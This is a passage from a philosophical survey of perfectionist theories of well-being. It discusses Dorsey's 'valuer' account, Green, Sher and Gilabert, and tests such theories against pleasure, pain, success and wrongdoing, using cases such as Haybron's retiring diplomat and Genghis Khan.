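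Groll and Lott admit that some cases remain open. A deer's skin is easy to pierce only as a side effect of being flexible, so a deer with tougher but equally flexible skin would be better off. Human vulnerability to heartbreak is different, because nobody can love without it. Some people see it as an injury that comes with love, and others think it gives people depth. Groll and Lott hold that there is some reason to keep it either way, since removing it would put love at risk. They say that whether heartbreak is also good for people in its own right depends on what one takes a human life to be.

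## Can being an agent or a valuer select better than being human?

Hursthouse's test of what people can rightly see as good would work just as well for any creature that acts on reasons. Perfectionists might therefore do better to start from the nature of agents, or of some other kind of being that includes people, than from human nature.

Dale Dorsey (2024), in *Prudential Perfectionism*, separates the form of perfectionism from the choice of which kind to apply it to. The form is that the good for an x is flourishing as an x, which means developing and exercising the characteristic capacities of an x with excellence. Dorsey calls the kind that matters most for a creature's good its central axiological category ("axiological" means "to do with value"). Traditional perfectionists take this category to be "human being".

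Like Copp and Sobel, Dorsey asks why the human kind should be the one that matters. He is also a Kansas City Royals fan, and no one thinks his good consists in flourishing as a Royals fan. He objects that Aristotle and Hurka start from the human category without arguing for it.

### Neanderthal neighbours

Dorsey imagines that the Neanderthals never died out. They evolve beside our ancestors, trade with them, and eventually share a society and form long friendships with them. The two species don't differ in intelligence or language, but Dorsey stipulates that, unlike real Neanderthals, these can't interbreed with our ancestors. If the good for a human is to flourish as a human, the good for a Neanderthal is to flourish as a Neanderthal. Two neighbours who think, work and make friends in the same way would then fall under fundamentally different accounts of what is good for them, which Dorsey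 finds absurd. He grants that species might matter to someone choosing a partner, but he doesn't think it could matter this much.

A traditional perfectionist can reply that if human and Neanderthal natures both include reasoning and friendship, the two neighbours have much the same goods. But the explanation is still odd, because friendship would be good for one neighbour because she is human and for the other because he is a Neanderthal, when the obvious explanation is something they have in common.

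Dorsey also compares the difference between species with differences among humans. Someone could claim that the good of nomads consists in travel and small mobile communities, and that the good of settled people consists in permanent shelter and roots. Dorsey doesn't believe this, but he asks why a perfectionist who draws a line between humans and Neanderthals shouldn't also draw one between nomads and settled people. The natural answer is that moving around and settling down are two ways of living a human life. Dorsey agrees that they are, but the answer assumes what the perfectionist was supposed to show, that the nomad's good depends on her being human and not on her being a nomad.

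One could add that a nomad can settle down and still exist, whereas she couldn't exist without being human. This is Hurka's kind of answer, and it marks a real difference between being a nomad and being human. But it also needs a reason to think that what a person can't lose has a special bearing on what is good for her, and Dorsey had already questioned that link in 2010.

### Responsible agents

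Some perfectionists never meant "human nature" in a biological sense. T. H. Green (1836–82), the leading British idealist, thought of persons as agents who are responsible for what they do. David Brink, who defends a similar view today, sets out Green's reasoning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Hill Green*. Green thought that animals and small children act on their strongest desire, or at most work out how to satisfy it, whereas a responsible agent can distinguish how strongly she wants something from how much authority the desire deserves. He describes a man who feels an impulse to take revenge, a bodily need, a call of duty and a fear of the consequences. While the man hesitates, these are only influences on him. He acts when he identifies himself with one and takes its object as his good for the time being.

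Green moves from this picture of agency to an account of the good:

1. A person isn't any one of her desires, or the whole set of them. Her self essentially includes the capacity to assess her desires and endorse some of them.
2. Responsible action expresses the self, so it exercises this capacity.
3. The proper aim of deliberation is therefore a life of activities in which reason governs thought and action.

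Brink thinks this argument promises to explain why people should care about their good. Someone could ask Hurka why she should want to develop her essence, but Green can answer that her good consists in exercising the capacities that make her subject to reasons. On this argument, any rational agent is committed to valuing rational agency, whatever else she wants. In *Normative Perfectionism and the Kantian Tradition*, Brink (2019) uses the same idea against Kant, who held that perfectionism can produce only hypothetical imperatives, which bind people only if they have some further goal. Brink replies that the demands of agency apply to every agent.

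In his 2010 article, Dorsey answered the argument by pointing out that a rational agent could be a hedonist. Suppose a woman weighs her desires and concludes that only pleasure is good for her. She goes on deliberating because it helps her choose her pleasures wisely, so she can value deliberation only as a means without contradicting herself. Green could point out that she trusts her reason, since she accepts its conclusions. But she can trust her reason, as people trust a thermometer, without thinking that using it is good for her in itself.

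Green also argued against hedonism directly. John Stuart Mill had said that a sense of dignity leads experienced people to prefer activities that use their higher faculties, even when those activities give them less pleasure. Green replied that this preference makes sense only if they think the activities have a value of their own. His reply might persuade a hedonist, but it appeals to her judgment about which activities are worthwhile and doesn't show that being an agent commits her to that judgment.

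There is also a gap between agency and well-being. Green held that when an agent pursues something as good, she must conceive of it as her own good. In his encyclopedia entry on Green, Brink concedes that this may confuse whose conception of the good it is with what the conception is about. On Green's behalf, he suggests that when someone adopts an end and builds her plans and feelings around it, success in it becomes part of her good, as children's welfare becomes part of a parent's good. This is plausible, but it makes things good for people more because they have adopted them and care about them than because they have the bare capacity to deliberate.

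Dorsey also notes that being a responsible agent seems the right starting point for a theory of moral responsibility, but that it is less clear why it should settle what is good for a person. And if all agents do value their own reason, a theory based on valuing can accommodate that too.

### Goals that people can't give up

George Sher looked for a basis for human goods in what people try to do. His *Beyond Neutrality* (1997) mainly defends the view that governments may promote good lives, but this requires an account of what good lives are. Sher arranges such accounts from subjective to objective. On the most subjective accounts, things have value because people want, choose or enjoy them. On the most objective, the value of an activity depends only on the activity itself. Between these is the view that value depends on the broad capacities people share, not on their preferences.

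Sher finds the source of value in "near-universal, near-unavoidable goals" (quoted in Henning 2010, *Natur und Freiheit im Perfektionismus*). The fundamental capacities are the ones tied to these goals. Someone can give up farming, but she can hardly give up trying to understand what is going on around her, because she would need some understanding even to carry out that decision. Sher hopes to support goods from a list by Derek Parfit, which includes moral goodness, knowledge, the development of one's abilities, being a good parent and the awareness of true beauty.

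The word "near" makes this rule more forgiving than Hurka's. A newborn who doesn't yet pursue understanding is an exception, and nobody has to conclude that she isn't human. Sher calls the result a "poor man's Aristotelianism". Henning thinks it is inconsistent, because Sher wanted to avoid relying on claims about human nature, and a claim about what nearly everyone can't help pursuing is such a claim. Henning would rather perfectionists openly defended a conception of human nature. Sher could answer that he gave up only essences, and that facts about what people pursue are available to anyone.

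It is harder to explain why an unavoidable goal should be good to pursue. If everyone became addicted to the same drug, getting it would be a near-universal goal and very difficult to give up, but the capacity to obtain it wouldn't become part of the human good. We could exclude the drug because addiction is a disorder, but that relies on the notion of healthy functioning that caused trouble for Hurka.

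### Capacities that ground dignity

Gilabert gives up looking for a neutral rule. He thinks a capacity matters to a person's well-being because it is valuable and she has it, and that it would not matter more for being part of human nature. He thinks that in some cases we would have reason to give ourselves capacities that human beings lack, such as the night vision of cats or the sonar of dolphins. Turton's winged cat, which was awkward for Kraut, would therefore not be a problem for Gilabert.

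Gilabert organizes the valuable capacities around dignity, which he defines as the status that makes it right to treat someone with respect and concern. A slave has this status even though the owner ignores it. The capacities that give people dignity include moral and prudential reasoning, theoretical knowledge, empathy, cooperation and sentience. A person's well-being consists, at least in part, in developing and exercising these capacities in a suitable balance. Nobody needs to have them all, so the theory covers a child who will never reason but can feel and care about other people. The theory also explains why a job can be bad for a worker who takes orders and repeats one operation all day, since it leaves his capacities for self-management and creativity unused.

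Gilabert denies that this is circular. We can use our judgments about what is good for people as evidence that a capacity is valuable, while the value of the capacity explains why exercising it is good for them. Similarly, smoke is evidence of a fire, and the fire explains the smoke. That seems to answer the charge, but it leaves open why these capacities are valuable and others aren't. Gilabert accepts that he now has a list of valuable capacities where the list theorist had a list of goods. He replies, much as Fletcher does, that every theory's explanations end somewhere, but he also argues that the idea of dignity unifies his list.

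Dignity helps a little, because what makes a person worthy of respect is a different question from what benefits her. Few people would say that we owe a man respect because he can torment others, and this gives us a reason to leave cruelty off the list without first deciding whether it is good for him. But the two questions may also have different answers. A capacity for self-sacrifice may deserve great respect even though using it may be very bad for the person who has it.

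### Valuers

Dorsey himself chooses "valuer" as the central category and calls his theory evaluative perfectionism. A valuer is a being that can value things, and its good is to exercise that capacity well. The valuing must be for one's own sake, as when people value a career or a fine meal. Valuing the *Mona Lisa* for its beauty, even when done well, isn't in itself good for the person doing it. Cats and newborn babies aren't valuers in his sense, so perfectionists will need other categories for them, perhaps "developing valuer" for a baby.

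Someone flourishes as a valuer to the extent that she meets these conditions:

- **Coherence.** Her values at any given time fit together. They can change over the years, so a schoolgirl who longs to play the trombone professionally and later prefers philosophy has done nothing wrong.
- **Appropriateness.** If some things are fit to be valued and others aren't, she values the right ones. Dorsey mentions Parfit's imaginary man who doesn't mind pain so long as it will fall on a future Tuesday.
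- **Success.** The things she values come about.

Success doesn't require effort. Suppose a woman values hearing the last movement of Beethoven's Ninth Symphony and doesn't care how she hears it. She could buy a ticket to a concert, or sit in a comfortable chair while her spouse puts on the record. Dorsey thinks she flourishes equally either way.

He has two reasons for thinking that this category isn't arbitrary. First, valuing something for one's own sake is obviously connected with one's own good in a way that the capacity for responsible action is not. Second, it is hard to believe that something could be good for a person if it doesn't appeal to her at all. The philosopher Peter Railton called a conception of someone's good that allows this "intolerably alienated". Fletcher's example is a theory on which well-being consists in filling certain social roles, so that people who fill these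 roles are doing well even if they loathe them.

Humans and Neanderthals are both valuers, so the same account covers both. It also covers the nomad and the settled person. If the nomad values travel and the settled person values a permanent home, different things are good for them for the same reason, since each thing is good for the person who values it.

### What each category selects

The table applies the four proposals to two of Williams's and Dorsey's trivial traits, to cruelty, and to Bertie Wooster's afternoon of throwing cards into a hat. Each entry is a judgment about how a defender of the proposal would most naturally apply it.

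| Basis of selection | Agriculture | Sex without regard to season | Cruelty | Wooster's afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible agency | Out | Out | Unclear | Barely counts |
| Near-universal goals | Out | Out | Probably out | In |
| Capacities behind dignity | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Valuing | Good for those who value it | Good for those who value it | Depends on what is appropriate | Good for Bertie |

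None of the proposals has much trouble with farming or seasonless sex. Someone who values neither is no worse off on Dorsey's theory, and a man who wants sex only in winter isn't failing at anything. Sher's rule gives the right result because people pursue goals under descriptions. Nearly everyone wants sex at some time, but hardly anyone aims to have it regardless of the season. His rule does admit other trivial goals, though. Nearly everyone aims several times a day to empty a full bladder, and nobody can put off that goal for long, but we don't consider it a foundation of a good life.

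Bertie's afternoon is hardest for the agency theorists to explain, since it takes so little deliberation. Brink acknowledges the worry that an appeal to rational nature is "empty or incomplete". He considers perfectionist explanations of goods that don't look perfectionist, and allows that we may end up accepting several kinds of good. It is easier to count the afternoon as good on the other proposals, since nearly everyone wants rest and enjoyment, sentience is on Gilabert's list, and Bertie values the afternoon highly.

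The proposals differ more sharply over cruelty. A torturer may be patient, thoughtful and free of impulse, so he can have excellent deliberative control. Green excludes him by arguing that people fully realize themselves only in a community whose members treat one another as ends. In Brink's account, Green argues that a deliberating agent looks for a permanent good, and that caring for others lets her good outlast her own life, which in a way compensates for her death. This gives people a reason to care about someone. But the torturer might find all the permanence he wants in his family, and then Green's argument wouldn't give him a reason to care about his victims.

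Sher's rule probably excludes cruelty, because most people manage without it. However, the desire for higher status than other people may be almost as hard to give up as the desire to understand the world, and humiliating rivals is one way to pursue status. Gilabert excludes cruelty simply by judging that it isn't a valuable capacity.

### Which things is it appropriate to value?

Suppose a man values tormenting people, and values it for his own sake. He has arranged his life around it, so his values are coherent, and he usually succeeds. If flourishing as a valuer required only coherence and success, he would be flourishing, and his cruelty would be good for him. Dorsey can avoid this result by counting the man's values as inappropriate. He says it seems inappropriate to value the torture of small children, but he is officially neutral on whether there are facts about what is appropriate.

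He does restrict such facts to ones about what it is fitting for valuers to value. It can't be a fact that pleasure, say, is good for people whatever they value, because then something would be good for people apart from their flourishing as valuers. He then needs to explain why it is unfitting for this man to value tormenting people. Saying that it does him no good would be circular, since the theory was meant to explain what does him good. Saying that cruelty is wrong doesn't settle the question either. A joke can be offensive and still be funny, and cruelty could likewise be wrong and still be something the man is right to see as a gain for himself.

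A more promising answer appeals to the nature of valuers. Perhaps anyone who values things has to respect other valuers to be consistent. Kantians have long hoped to show something like this. But the torturer can reply, much as the hedonist replied to Green, that he finds his own capacity to value things useful and doesn't see why that should make him care about anyone else's.

The selection problem therefore comes back in a smaller form. Dorsey only has to sort through the things people actually value, not everything human beings can do, because a trivial capacity benefits nobody who is indifferent to it. But people can value trivial things, as the mathematician who counts blades of grass does. If she values the count for her own sake, her values fit together and she finishes counting, Dorsey must either accept that the count is good for her or call it an inappropriate thing to value. If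 he calls it inappropriate, he can't justify this by saying that she is a valuer, because she was exercising her capacity to value when she chose to count the grass.

### How close is this to a desire theory?

If Dorsey accepts that the count is good for her, he gives the same verdict as a desire theorist. He expects the comparison and points out several differences. Valuing something is more than wanting it, so a smoker can crave cigarettes without valuing them. Some things may also be inappropriate to value, whereas a simple desire theory has no such limit. The two theories also attach value to different things. If a woman values being a parent, a value-fulfilment theory, which holds that people's lives go well when they realize their values, implies that being a parent is what is good for her. On Dorsey's theory, flourishing as a valuer is what is good for her, and being a parent is part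 of what that involves. He classes the theory as objective because flourishing as a valuer is good for her whatever she thinks of it.

Without the standard of appropriateness, though, it is hard to think of a life that Dorsey's theory and a value-fulfilment theory would rate differently. They would sometimes differ on a looser version he mentions, on which valuing well has some worth even when it achieves nothing, but he prefers the stricter version. Sher calls a theory subjectivist if it traces all value to people's actual or ideal desires, choices and enjoyments, and perfectionist if it doesn't. Dorsey's theory seems subjectivist if nothing is inappropriate to value. If some things are, it is perfectionist, but then the standard of appropriateness does most of the selecting.

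Prinzing suggests that perfectionism can explain other theories of well-being, and the proposal can be read this way. Being a valuer would explain why it matters to someone's good that she gets what she values, and a value-fulfilment theory would specify what is good for her. This is a real explanation, and the grass-counter might accept it. But it makes developing and exercising capacities much less important than perfectionists usually want. The woman listening to Beethoven in her chair has used her capacity to value things, and the rest of her flourishing depended on her spouse putting on the record.

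## Do the selected capacities give the right verdicts on pleasure, pain, success and wrongdoing?

Dorsey can explain why the woman in her chair had a good evening, because she values the symphony. A perfectionist who starts from rational, social, emotional and physical capacities has to explain it by how the woman uses those capacities, and she uses them very little. So even if a rule selected exactly these capacities and left out cruelty and fire-making, we would still need to check what the theory implies about particular lives.

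### Pleasure

Haybron's *Well-Being and Virtue* (2007) describes Angela, a senior British diplomat about to retire at 62. She can afford a villa in Tuscany, where she would eat and drink with friends, walk, read, and live closer to her grandchildren in Milan. When a crisis breaks out abroad, her superiors ask her to take a post in which she might help prevent a war. She finds such work rewarding but has had enough of it. She accepts anyway, serves well for six years, and has five quiet years of retirement before dying of a stroke that would also have killed her if she had refused.

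Haybron thinks refusing the job would clearly have been better for her. But by accepting it she used her judgment and social skills more fully than she could have in Tuscany, so perfectionists seem to have to say that accepting was better for her. Some Aristotelians would add that a truly virtuous person doesn't regard a virtuous choice as a sacrifice. Haybron replies that if her superiors took her decision for granted and kept demanding more, she would be right to feel insulted, because she did give something up.

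Aristotle thought that excellent activity is itself pleasant, and Angela does enjoy diplomacy. But Bradford (2016), in *Problems for Perfectionism*, points out that the case concerns the passive pleasure of creature comforts, so her enjoyment of diplomacy doesn't settle it.

In *Working Hard and Kicking Back*, Kauppinen (2009) replies that Haybron counts only the capacities Angela will exercise from now on, whereas perfection is a property of a whole life. Angela has given decades to diplomacy and neglected family and leisure. If she now gives those parts of her nature a leading role, her life as a whole becomes more balanced and so more perfect. Kauppinen also imagines a diplomat who has taken it easy throughout her career and gets her first chance at demanding work at Angela's age. It seems best for her to take the job.

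He offers two versions of the view. In the first, people can exercise each capacity whenever they like, as long as the proportions are right. In the second, the natural stages of life largely determine the timing, and a woman of Angela's age does best to pass on what she has learned and enjoy good company.

Kauppinen uses an example with three capacities to show how a perfectionist could trade off total development against balance. A person develops and exercises each capacity over her lifetime to a degree between 0 and 100, and the more central capacities carry more weight.

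| | Weight | Angela keeps working | Angela retires early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity A, which diplomacy uses more | 1.5 | 80 | 60 |
| Capacity B | 1 | 50 | 50 |
| Capacity C, which retirement uses more | 0.8 | 20 | 37 |
| Weighted total | | 186 | 169.6 |
| Sum of distances from her average | | 60 | 24 |
| Total minus imbalance | | 126 | 145.6 |

(Kauppinen gives 25 and 144.6 as the last two figures for early retirement, because of a small slip in addition.)

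Working gives Angela the higher total, but retirement scores higher once imbalance is penalized. The result depends on how heavy the penalty is. Kauppinen mentions a milder rule that subtracts only shortfalls below the average. Under that rule, retirement leads by just 157.6 to 156, and raising the weight of capacity A from 1.5 to 1.6 would put working ahead. He made up the figures to show that the calculation is possible, so they aren't evidence about what is good for Angela.

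Balance also doesn't seem to be the main reason retirement would be good for her. Suppose a colleague is just as tired but has always spent long summers in Tuscany with her family, so her life is already well balanced. Retirement would still be far more pleasant for the colleague, and it still seems better for her. Kauppinen could appeal to her stage of life, but that wouldn't help with an equally tired colleague of forty-five.

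Bradford worries instead that if we should exercise every capacity, presumably we should exercise those for pain and sadness too, and someone with a cheerful life would be missing out on grief. Her solution, which Dorsey attacked, is to count the pursuit of pleasure as a central capacity. Michael Hayes's *Finding Pleasure and Satisfaction in Perfectionism* (2021) is a later attempt to make room for pleasure. On Bradford's solution, Angela exercises a central capacity just by enjoying herself on her terrace. But she exercises others less than she would at work, so we need to know how much successful pleasure-seeking counts relative to them.

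Haybron also asks whether perfectionists can give the right reason why pleasure is good. Most people think it is good because of how it feels. He considers several Aristotelian alternatives: that pleasure just is unimpeded activity, that it indicates something valuable, that it completes an excellent activity, that it is a kind of good mental functioning, or that it is a bonus on top of excellent activity. Calling it a bonus assumes that it is already valuable. The other suggestions tie its value to how well people function. Haybron objects that one excellent reason to restore the functioning of a child with leukemia is to relieve her suffering, so it is odd to say that her suffering is bad because it impairs her functioning. We also give her painkillers even though they can inhibit her functioning.

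### Pain

A toothache exercises the senses as fully as a massage does. Fletcher (2022) observes in *A Painful End for Perfectionism?* that if exercising the capacity to feel is what makes a massage good, the toothache should be good as well. Kraut's idea that pain is a disorder of the senses fails for a toothache, just as it did for the poke with a stick. It fits phantom limb pain better, which does come from a disordered nervous system. But if one person's injured leg and another person's missing leg hurt equally badly for an hour, the two pains are equally bad in themselves, whether or not the nerves are in order.

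Bradford's answer, which Fletcher considers the best available to perfectionists, is to look at practical rationality instead of the senses. She calls her account tripartite. A capacity can succeed, it can lie idle, or it can operate and produce the wrong outcome, which she calls "malfillment". Malfillment is bad in itself, and not merely the absence of something good. Bradford explains the badness of pain as follows:

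1. Nearly everyone has the general aim of feeling good rather than bad.
2. Someone in pain is failing to achieve that aim.
3. Adopting an aim and failing to achieve it is a malfillment of practical rationality.
4. So the pain is bad for her.

The same reasoning makes a massage good, because the person receiving it is achieving her aim. It also applies in the same way to the injured leg and the missing leg. Bradford's argument does not assume that pain is bad, so it avoids the circularity in Kraut's claim that the senses are disordered from the point of view of well-being.

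The aim isn't quite universal, because some people seem to seek out pain for its own sake. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who wants to feel bad, unexpectedly feels a moment of pleasure, and then feels terribly guilty about it. On Bradford's account, the pleasure is bad for him and the guilt is good for him. This is odd, but Fletcher doesn't rest his case on it, because few of us can be confident about what such a life is like.

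He relies instead on newborn babies. Their pain is bad for them, but they probably don't have the aim of feeling good. To have an aim, a creature has to be able to think in some way about what it aims at. The areas of the brain that adults use to plan and carry out intentions are very undeveloped at birth, and a newborn has little use for plans, because she can't act on them.

Newborns' crying, grimacing and changes in heart rate are evidence against a perfectionist who denies that they feel pain, as are brain scans of babies less than a week old, which show much the same activity as scans of adults exposed to the same stimulus. She could instead accept that babies feel pain but deny that it is bad for them. She would then have to explain why everyone thinks otherwise, perhaps by saying that evolution made adults overgeneralize from their own case because the mistake keeps babies safe. She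 could add that we still have moral reasons to prevent the pain, because it usually comes with bodily damage. Fletcher admits that he can't refute this without begging the question, but we are much surer that pain is bad for babies than we are of any theory of well-being.

Perhaps babies have something simpler than an aim, such as a desire not to hurt. Pain would then frustrate that desire, but it is hard to say which capacity would have failed. An adult who sets herself an aim and misses it has at least failed at something, but someone can have a frustrated desire without failing at anything. Fletcher wants Tottenham Hotspur to win the Premier League every season, and he isn't a flawed desirer when they don't.

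The remaining option is to use one theory for babies and another for adults. Pain would be bad for babies because of how it feels, and bad for adults only because they have failed to achieve an aim. If the feeling were also bad for adults, perfectionism wouldn't explain why. But it is hard to see why the feeling should stop mattering as a child grows up. Bradford herself has written that it would be peculiar if the explanation were different for babies and animals.

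Kauppinen's later proposal in *Epistemic Welfare Bads and Other Failures of Reason* (2022) may help. He thinks that people flourish when they realize the aims built into their fundamental capacities, and he counts both reason and the capacity for pleasant and unpleasant experience among these. Newborns have the second capacity, so if its built-in aim is to feel good, it fails by its own standard when they are in pain. But it is hard to show that this is its aim. The capacity to feel pain seems to be useful mainly as a warning of injury, and it succeeds in that role when pain makes a child pull her hand off a stove.

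Bradford acknowledges that perfectionists have to give up the natural thought that pain is bad because it hurts. Hedonists and list theorists can both accept this thought, and their shorter explanation seems better here.

### Success

Von Kriegstein argues that perfectionism also fails to account for knowledge and achievement, because both require success, and success depends partly on luck. Perfectionists can't treat this problem as marginal, as they might with newborns, because they usually present knowledge and achievement as their best examples.

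Suppose two detectives reason equally well from equally strong evidence, but someone has planted the evidence in one of the cases. That detective ends up with a justified false belief, while the other knows who the murderer is. They have exercised theoretical rationality equally, so if that is all that matters, knowing is no better for a detective than being blamelessly wrong. In von Kriegstein's own example, which is about achievement, two equally strong candidates apply to the University of Southern California in successive years. The university accepts the first and rejects the second, only because it gave unusually many places to rowers in the second year. The first has achieved something and the second has failed competently, but both have exercised their capacities equally.

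Perfectionism can explain why forced labour is bad for an enslaved person when it prevents her from developing her reason at all. His objection concerns only people who have already exercised their capacities to the same degree.

He thinks perfectionists should accept the conclusion. Knowledge and achievement would still be good, because they include good reasoning and effort, but justified error and competent failure would be just as good. This is hard to believe. When the Wright brothers finally flew, their local newspaper praised their grit and persistence, but above all their success. If they had worked just as well and never left the ground, most people would think something good was missing from their lives.

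Hurka suggested that human beings are essentially situated in the world, and that successful relations with the world therefore matter to their perfection. But people are just as situated in the world when they fail, so we also need a reason to think that success contributes to their perfection.

Sher and Bradford suggest, more promisingly, that capacities have goals of their own. Sher argues that theoretical reason aims at truth, because we can hardly wonder about something without being guided by whether it is true. Von Kriegstein finds this convincing but notes that a true belief can fall short of knowledge. Bradford says that the point of the rational capacity is knowledge, understanding or whatever the best epistemic state is. That would give the right result, but it needs more argument. And even if a capacity has a goal, someone who reaches it needn't have exercised the capacity better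 than someone who doesn't, since both applicants pursued admission equally well.

Sher could reply that he never valued mere exercise. He says that *successful* exercise has value, so the first applicant is better off by definition. But this changes the Perfection Principle. Perfectionists had hoped to derive the claim that success matters from their basic principle, and they would then have to defend it as part of that principle.

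Bradford's account of what makes achievements valuable also has trouble explaining why success matters. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she defines an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. In *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2018), Hirji sets out Bradford's reasons for thinking that difficulty matters. Climbing Everest is a great achievement although being at the top has little value in itself, and taking a helicopter there would be no achievement. If two writers produce equally good novels, and one of them does it while losing his wife, his house and his dog, his is the greater achievement. Bradford explains this by saying that effort exercises the will, which she counts as a characteristic human capacity. But a climber who turns back just below the summit may have exercised her will as much as one who reaches it.

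Hirji argues that effort is the wrong measure of an achievement's value. She adapts Virginia Woolf's story about Shakespeare's equally gifted sister. William goes to school and to London and writes masterpieces, while Judith does housework, marries against her will and scribbles mediocre sonnets on scraps of paper. If Judith struggles harder, Bradford's view implies that her achievement has more essential value than William's, meaning the value it has simply as an achievement. Bradford's view also implies that her achievement would have had less essential value if she had had an easier life and written much better poems. Hirji also considers a violinist who, after months of practice, plays a very complex piece without effort. His ease is part of what makes the performance impressive, because it shows how far he has developed his skill.

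She proposes that an achievement tests the limits of any one of several capacities, including creativity, physical ability and the will. People fully realize some of these only by producing something of a certain quality. Judith shows great strength of will, but she never fully realizes her creative ability because she never writes the poems she could have written.

Von Kriegstein can also explain Judith's loss, since her circumstances kept her from developing her talent. A better test is another of Hirji's examples, in which a talented scientist fails to find a cure because a jealous colleague has contaminated her samples. Hirji thinks that the scientist hasn't fully realized her ability. This is more plausible than saying the same about the rejected applicant, because a scientist makes a discovery herself, whereas an admissions office decides who gets a place. But the scientist did everything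 as well as she would have with clean samples. It seems we can say that she realized her ability less fully only if we assume that the discovery itself matters.

Bradford's tripartite account implies that failing is bad in itself. The rejected applicant might then be worse off than a friend who never applied, unless the good of her effort makes up for the failure. In *Failure*, Bradford argues that failure is complex and that its badness doesn't mirror the value of achievement.

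Kauppinen builds success into his account of reason. He thinks practical reason aims at competently realizing worthwhile ends that fit together, so a good intention isn't enough. He also doubts that every difficult success benefits the person who achieves it. In his view, an inelegant, stupid and joyless climb up Everest does nothing for the climber, however much effort it takes. He can therefore say that the mathematician who counts blades of grass ends up with a total that isn't worth having. But this relies on a judgment about which ends are worthwhile, and she may not share it.

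### Wrongdoing

That judgment also matters for people who do great harm with great skill. Haybron's example is Genghis Khan, who directed the slaughter of tens of millions of people, apparently with the approval of his culture's moral code. Haybron finds it hard to see why we should deny that Khan's life went well for him. He suggests that calling such a life happy may sound wrong because the story contains so much misery, though other people suffered nearly all of it. The real Khan had a difficult childhood and tended to kill anyone whose loyalty he questioned, so Haybron also invents the equally ruthless "Shmengis Khan", who has the unwavering support of loving friends and family.

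Aristotelians reply that people with no concern for others lead stunted lives. This may be true of a complete monster, but Haybron asks about a successful slaveholder in the American South who has a loving family and the respect of his neighbours. He has enough moral commitment for a rich life among the people he cares about. It is hard to say what he lacks that an equally comfortable neighbour who wronged nobody has.

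For Hurka, perfection need not include acting morally towards others, so he can accept that Genghis Khan's plans rate very highly for extent and organization. They covered a large part of Asia and governed the plans of whole armies. Kauppinen (2009) similarly says that perfectionists shouldn't make moral virtue part of the definition of excellence.

Bradford's definition of achievement requires a difficult process, competently carried out, but not a product worth producing. An elaborate fraud or a terrorist attack can therefore be an achievement, though one that nobody should have pursued. Its value as an achievement comes largely from exercising will and reason, which fraudsters can do. Bradford's account concerns value in general, but combined with the Perfection Principle, it implies that the fraud is in one respect good for the swindler. Simon Keller, who doesn't rely on perfectionism,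 also thinks that achieving a goal benefits a person in one respect, even if the goal is immoral.

This is easier to accept than it first appears. Suppose two tyrants have the same palaces, pleasures and loyal families, but one inherited his empire and the other won it through years of brilliant planning. Hurka's theory implies that the conqueror's life contains something good that the heir's lacks. We would say the same when comparing a man who built a business with a man who inherited one. A theory that selects reason and excludes cruelty doesn't imply that the conqueror benefits from his cruelty as such, which would be a much worse thing to say. Haybron also answers the objection that no decent parent would wish Khan's life on a child. Parents want their children to be good people as well as to do well, and may care more about their being good.

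The alternative is to count only admirable activity as perfection. Haybron argues against this with the case of Frank, a successful artist who adopts Dennis, a severely disabled boy whose parents have died. Frank cares for him lovingly but gives up his serious art, most of his social life, sailing, chess and playing in a jazz band. He lives more admirably than before but uses fewer of his capacities. If perfection is whatever is most admirable, adopting Dennis made Frank better off and so was not a sacrifice. We can recognize the sacrifice by defining perfection as the fullest exercise of human capacities, but then we also have to accept that Khan may have flourished. For a theory of well-being, this second definition seems the better choice.

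Kauppinen's later account might avoid the choice. If practical reason aims at worthwhile ends, Khan's campaigns were failures of reason however well he planned them, while Frank gains something by caring for Dennis and loses something by giving up his art. But the slaveholder may have good ends, such as feeding his family and making his farm prosper. His means are wrong, but Kauppinen judges means by whether they achieve the end efficiently.

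Haybron thinks that perfectionists will always face such cases because they have mistaken one kind of value for another. People ask how well someone is doing to decide who needs help, and how excellent someone is to decide whom to trust, befriend or imitate. How well someone is doing depends on whether she is reaching her goals, in a broad sense that includes finding her life pleasant. Bradford's account of pain partly meets this objection, since it explains why pain is bad by an aim that the sufferer has. Kauppinen's account doesn't meet it in the same way, because it holds that the aim of pursuing worthwhile ends belongs to reason itself, whether or not the person cares about it, and Khan regretted only that parts of the world were still unconquered when he died.

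## If our judgments about value choose the traits, does human nature explain anything?

Perfectionists can repair most of these verdicts. If pleasure is missing from the list of goods, they can count the pursuit of pleasure as a central capacity. If the theory implies that competent failure is as good as achievement, they can add that every capacity has a goal and that fully exercising a capacity requires reaching its goal. After enough repairs, the theory will include knowledge, friendship and pleasure and leave out cruelty and fire-making. But anyone who already believed in those goods could have got the same result by listing them.

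Von Kriegstein says that a perfectionist fine-tunes her theory when she adjusts her account of human nature, or of what exercising a capacity involves, until it yields the goods she already believed in. He thinks this undermines the indirect argument for the Perfection Principle. A direct argument gives a reason to think that developing and exercising central capacities is good for people. The indirect argument is that the principle implies that knowledge, friendship and achievement are good for people, almost everyone agrees that they are, and one principle that explains them all is better than an unexplained list. Recent perfectionists have relied increasingly on the indirect argument, and according to von Kriegstein, Bradford offers no other.

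A match between a theory and our beliefs supports the theory only if the two could have failed to match. Someone who is willing to change her account of human nature until it gives the right list of goods is certain to succeed, so her success is no evidence for the account. Von Kriegstein compares this with hedonism. A committed hedonist has good reason to try to show that virtue brings pleasure. But it would be strange to urge an undecided person to become a hedonist so that she can explain why virtue is good for her.

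### Finding the rule and explaining the goods

Sher warned about a different fault, the circularity of a rule that itself refers to value. A rule can be fine-tuned to fit our judgments about value without referring to value. Hurka's rule, for example, mentions only essence and life, even though he rejected earlier candidates partly because they selected things like making fire and taking up space.

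As Gilabert's comparison with smoke and fire showed, people can use their judgments about value as evidence without making the explanation circular. So human nature may still explain human goods even when a theory of it has been fine-tuned to fit those judgments. But because the theory was revised until it fit, the fit is a poor reason to believe the explanation.

How poor the explanation is depends on whether the revisions have independent support, and in perfectionism the better supported ones tend to give less satisfying results. Sher's goal for theoretical reason, truth, is well supported but falls short of knowledge. His account of practical reason has a similar shortfall, because it says we exercise practical reason successfully when we base a decision on our weightiest reasons, which we can do without achieving anything. Bradford's goals are the ones perfectionists want, but they have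 less support.

The same thing happens with the rules for central capacities. Hurka's rule was strict enough to leave out pleasure, which he eventually added as a separate good. Bradford's rule is looser. She asks which capacities are characteristic of human beings, so she can include practical rationality, the will and the pursuit of pleasure. Her list fits our beliefs better, but a looser rule could also have fitted many other lists.

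### Dorsey's test

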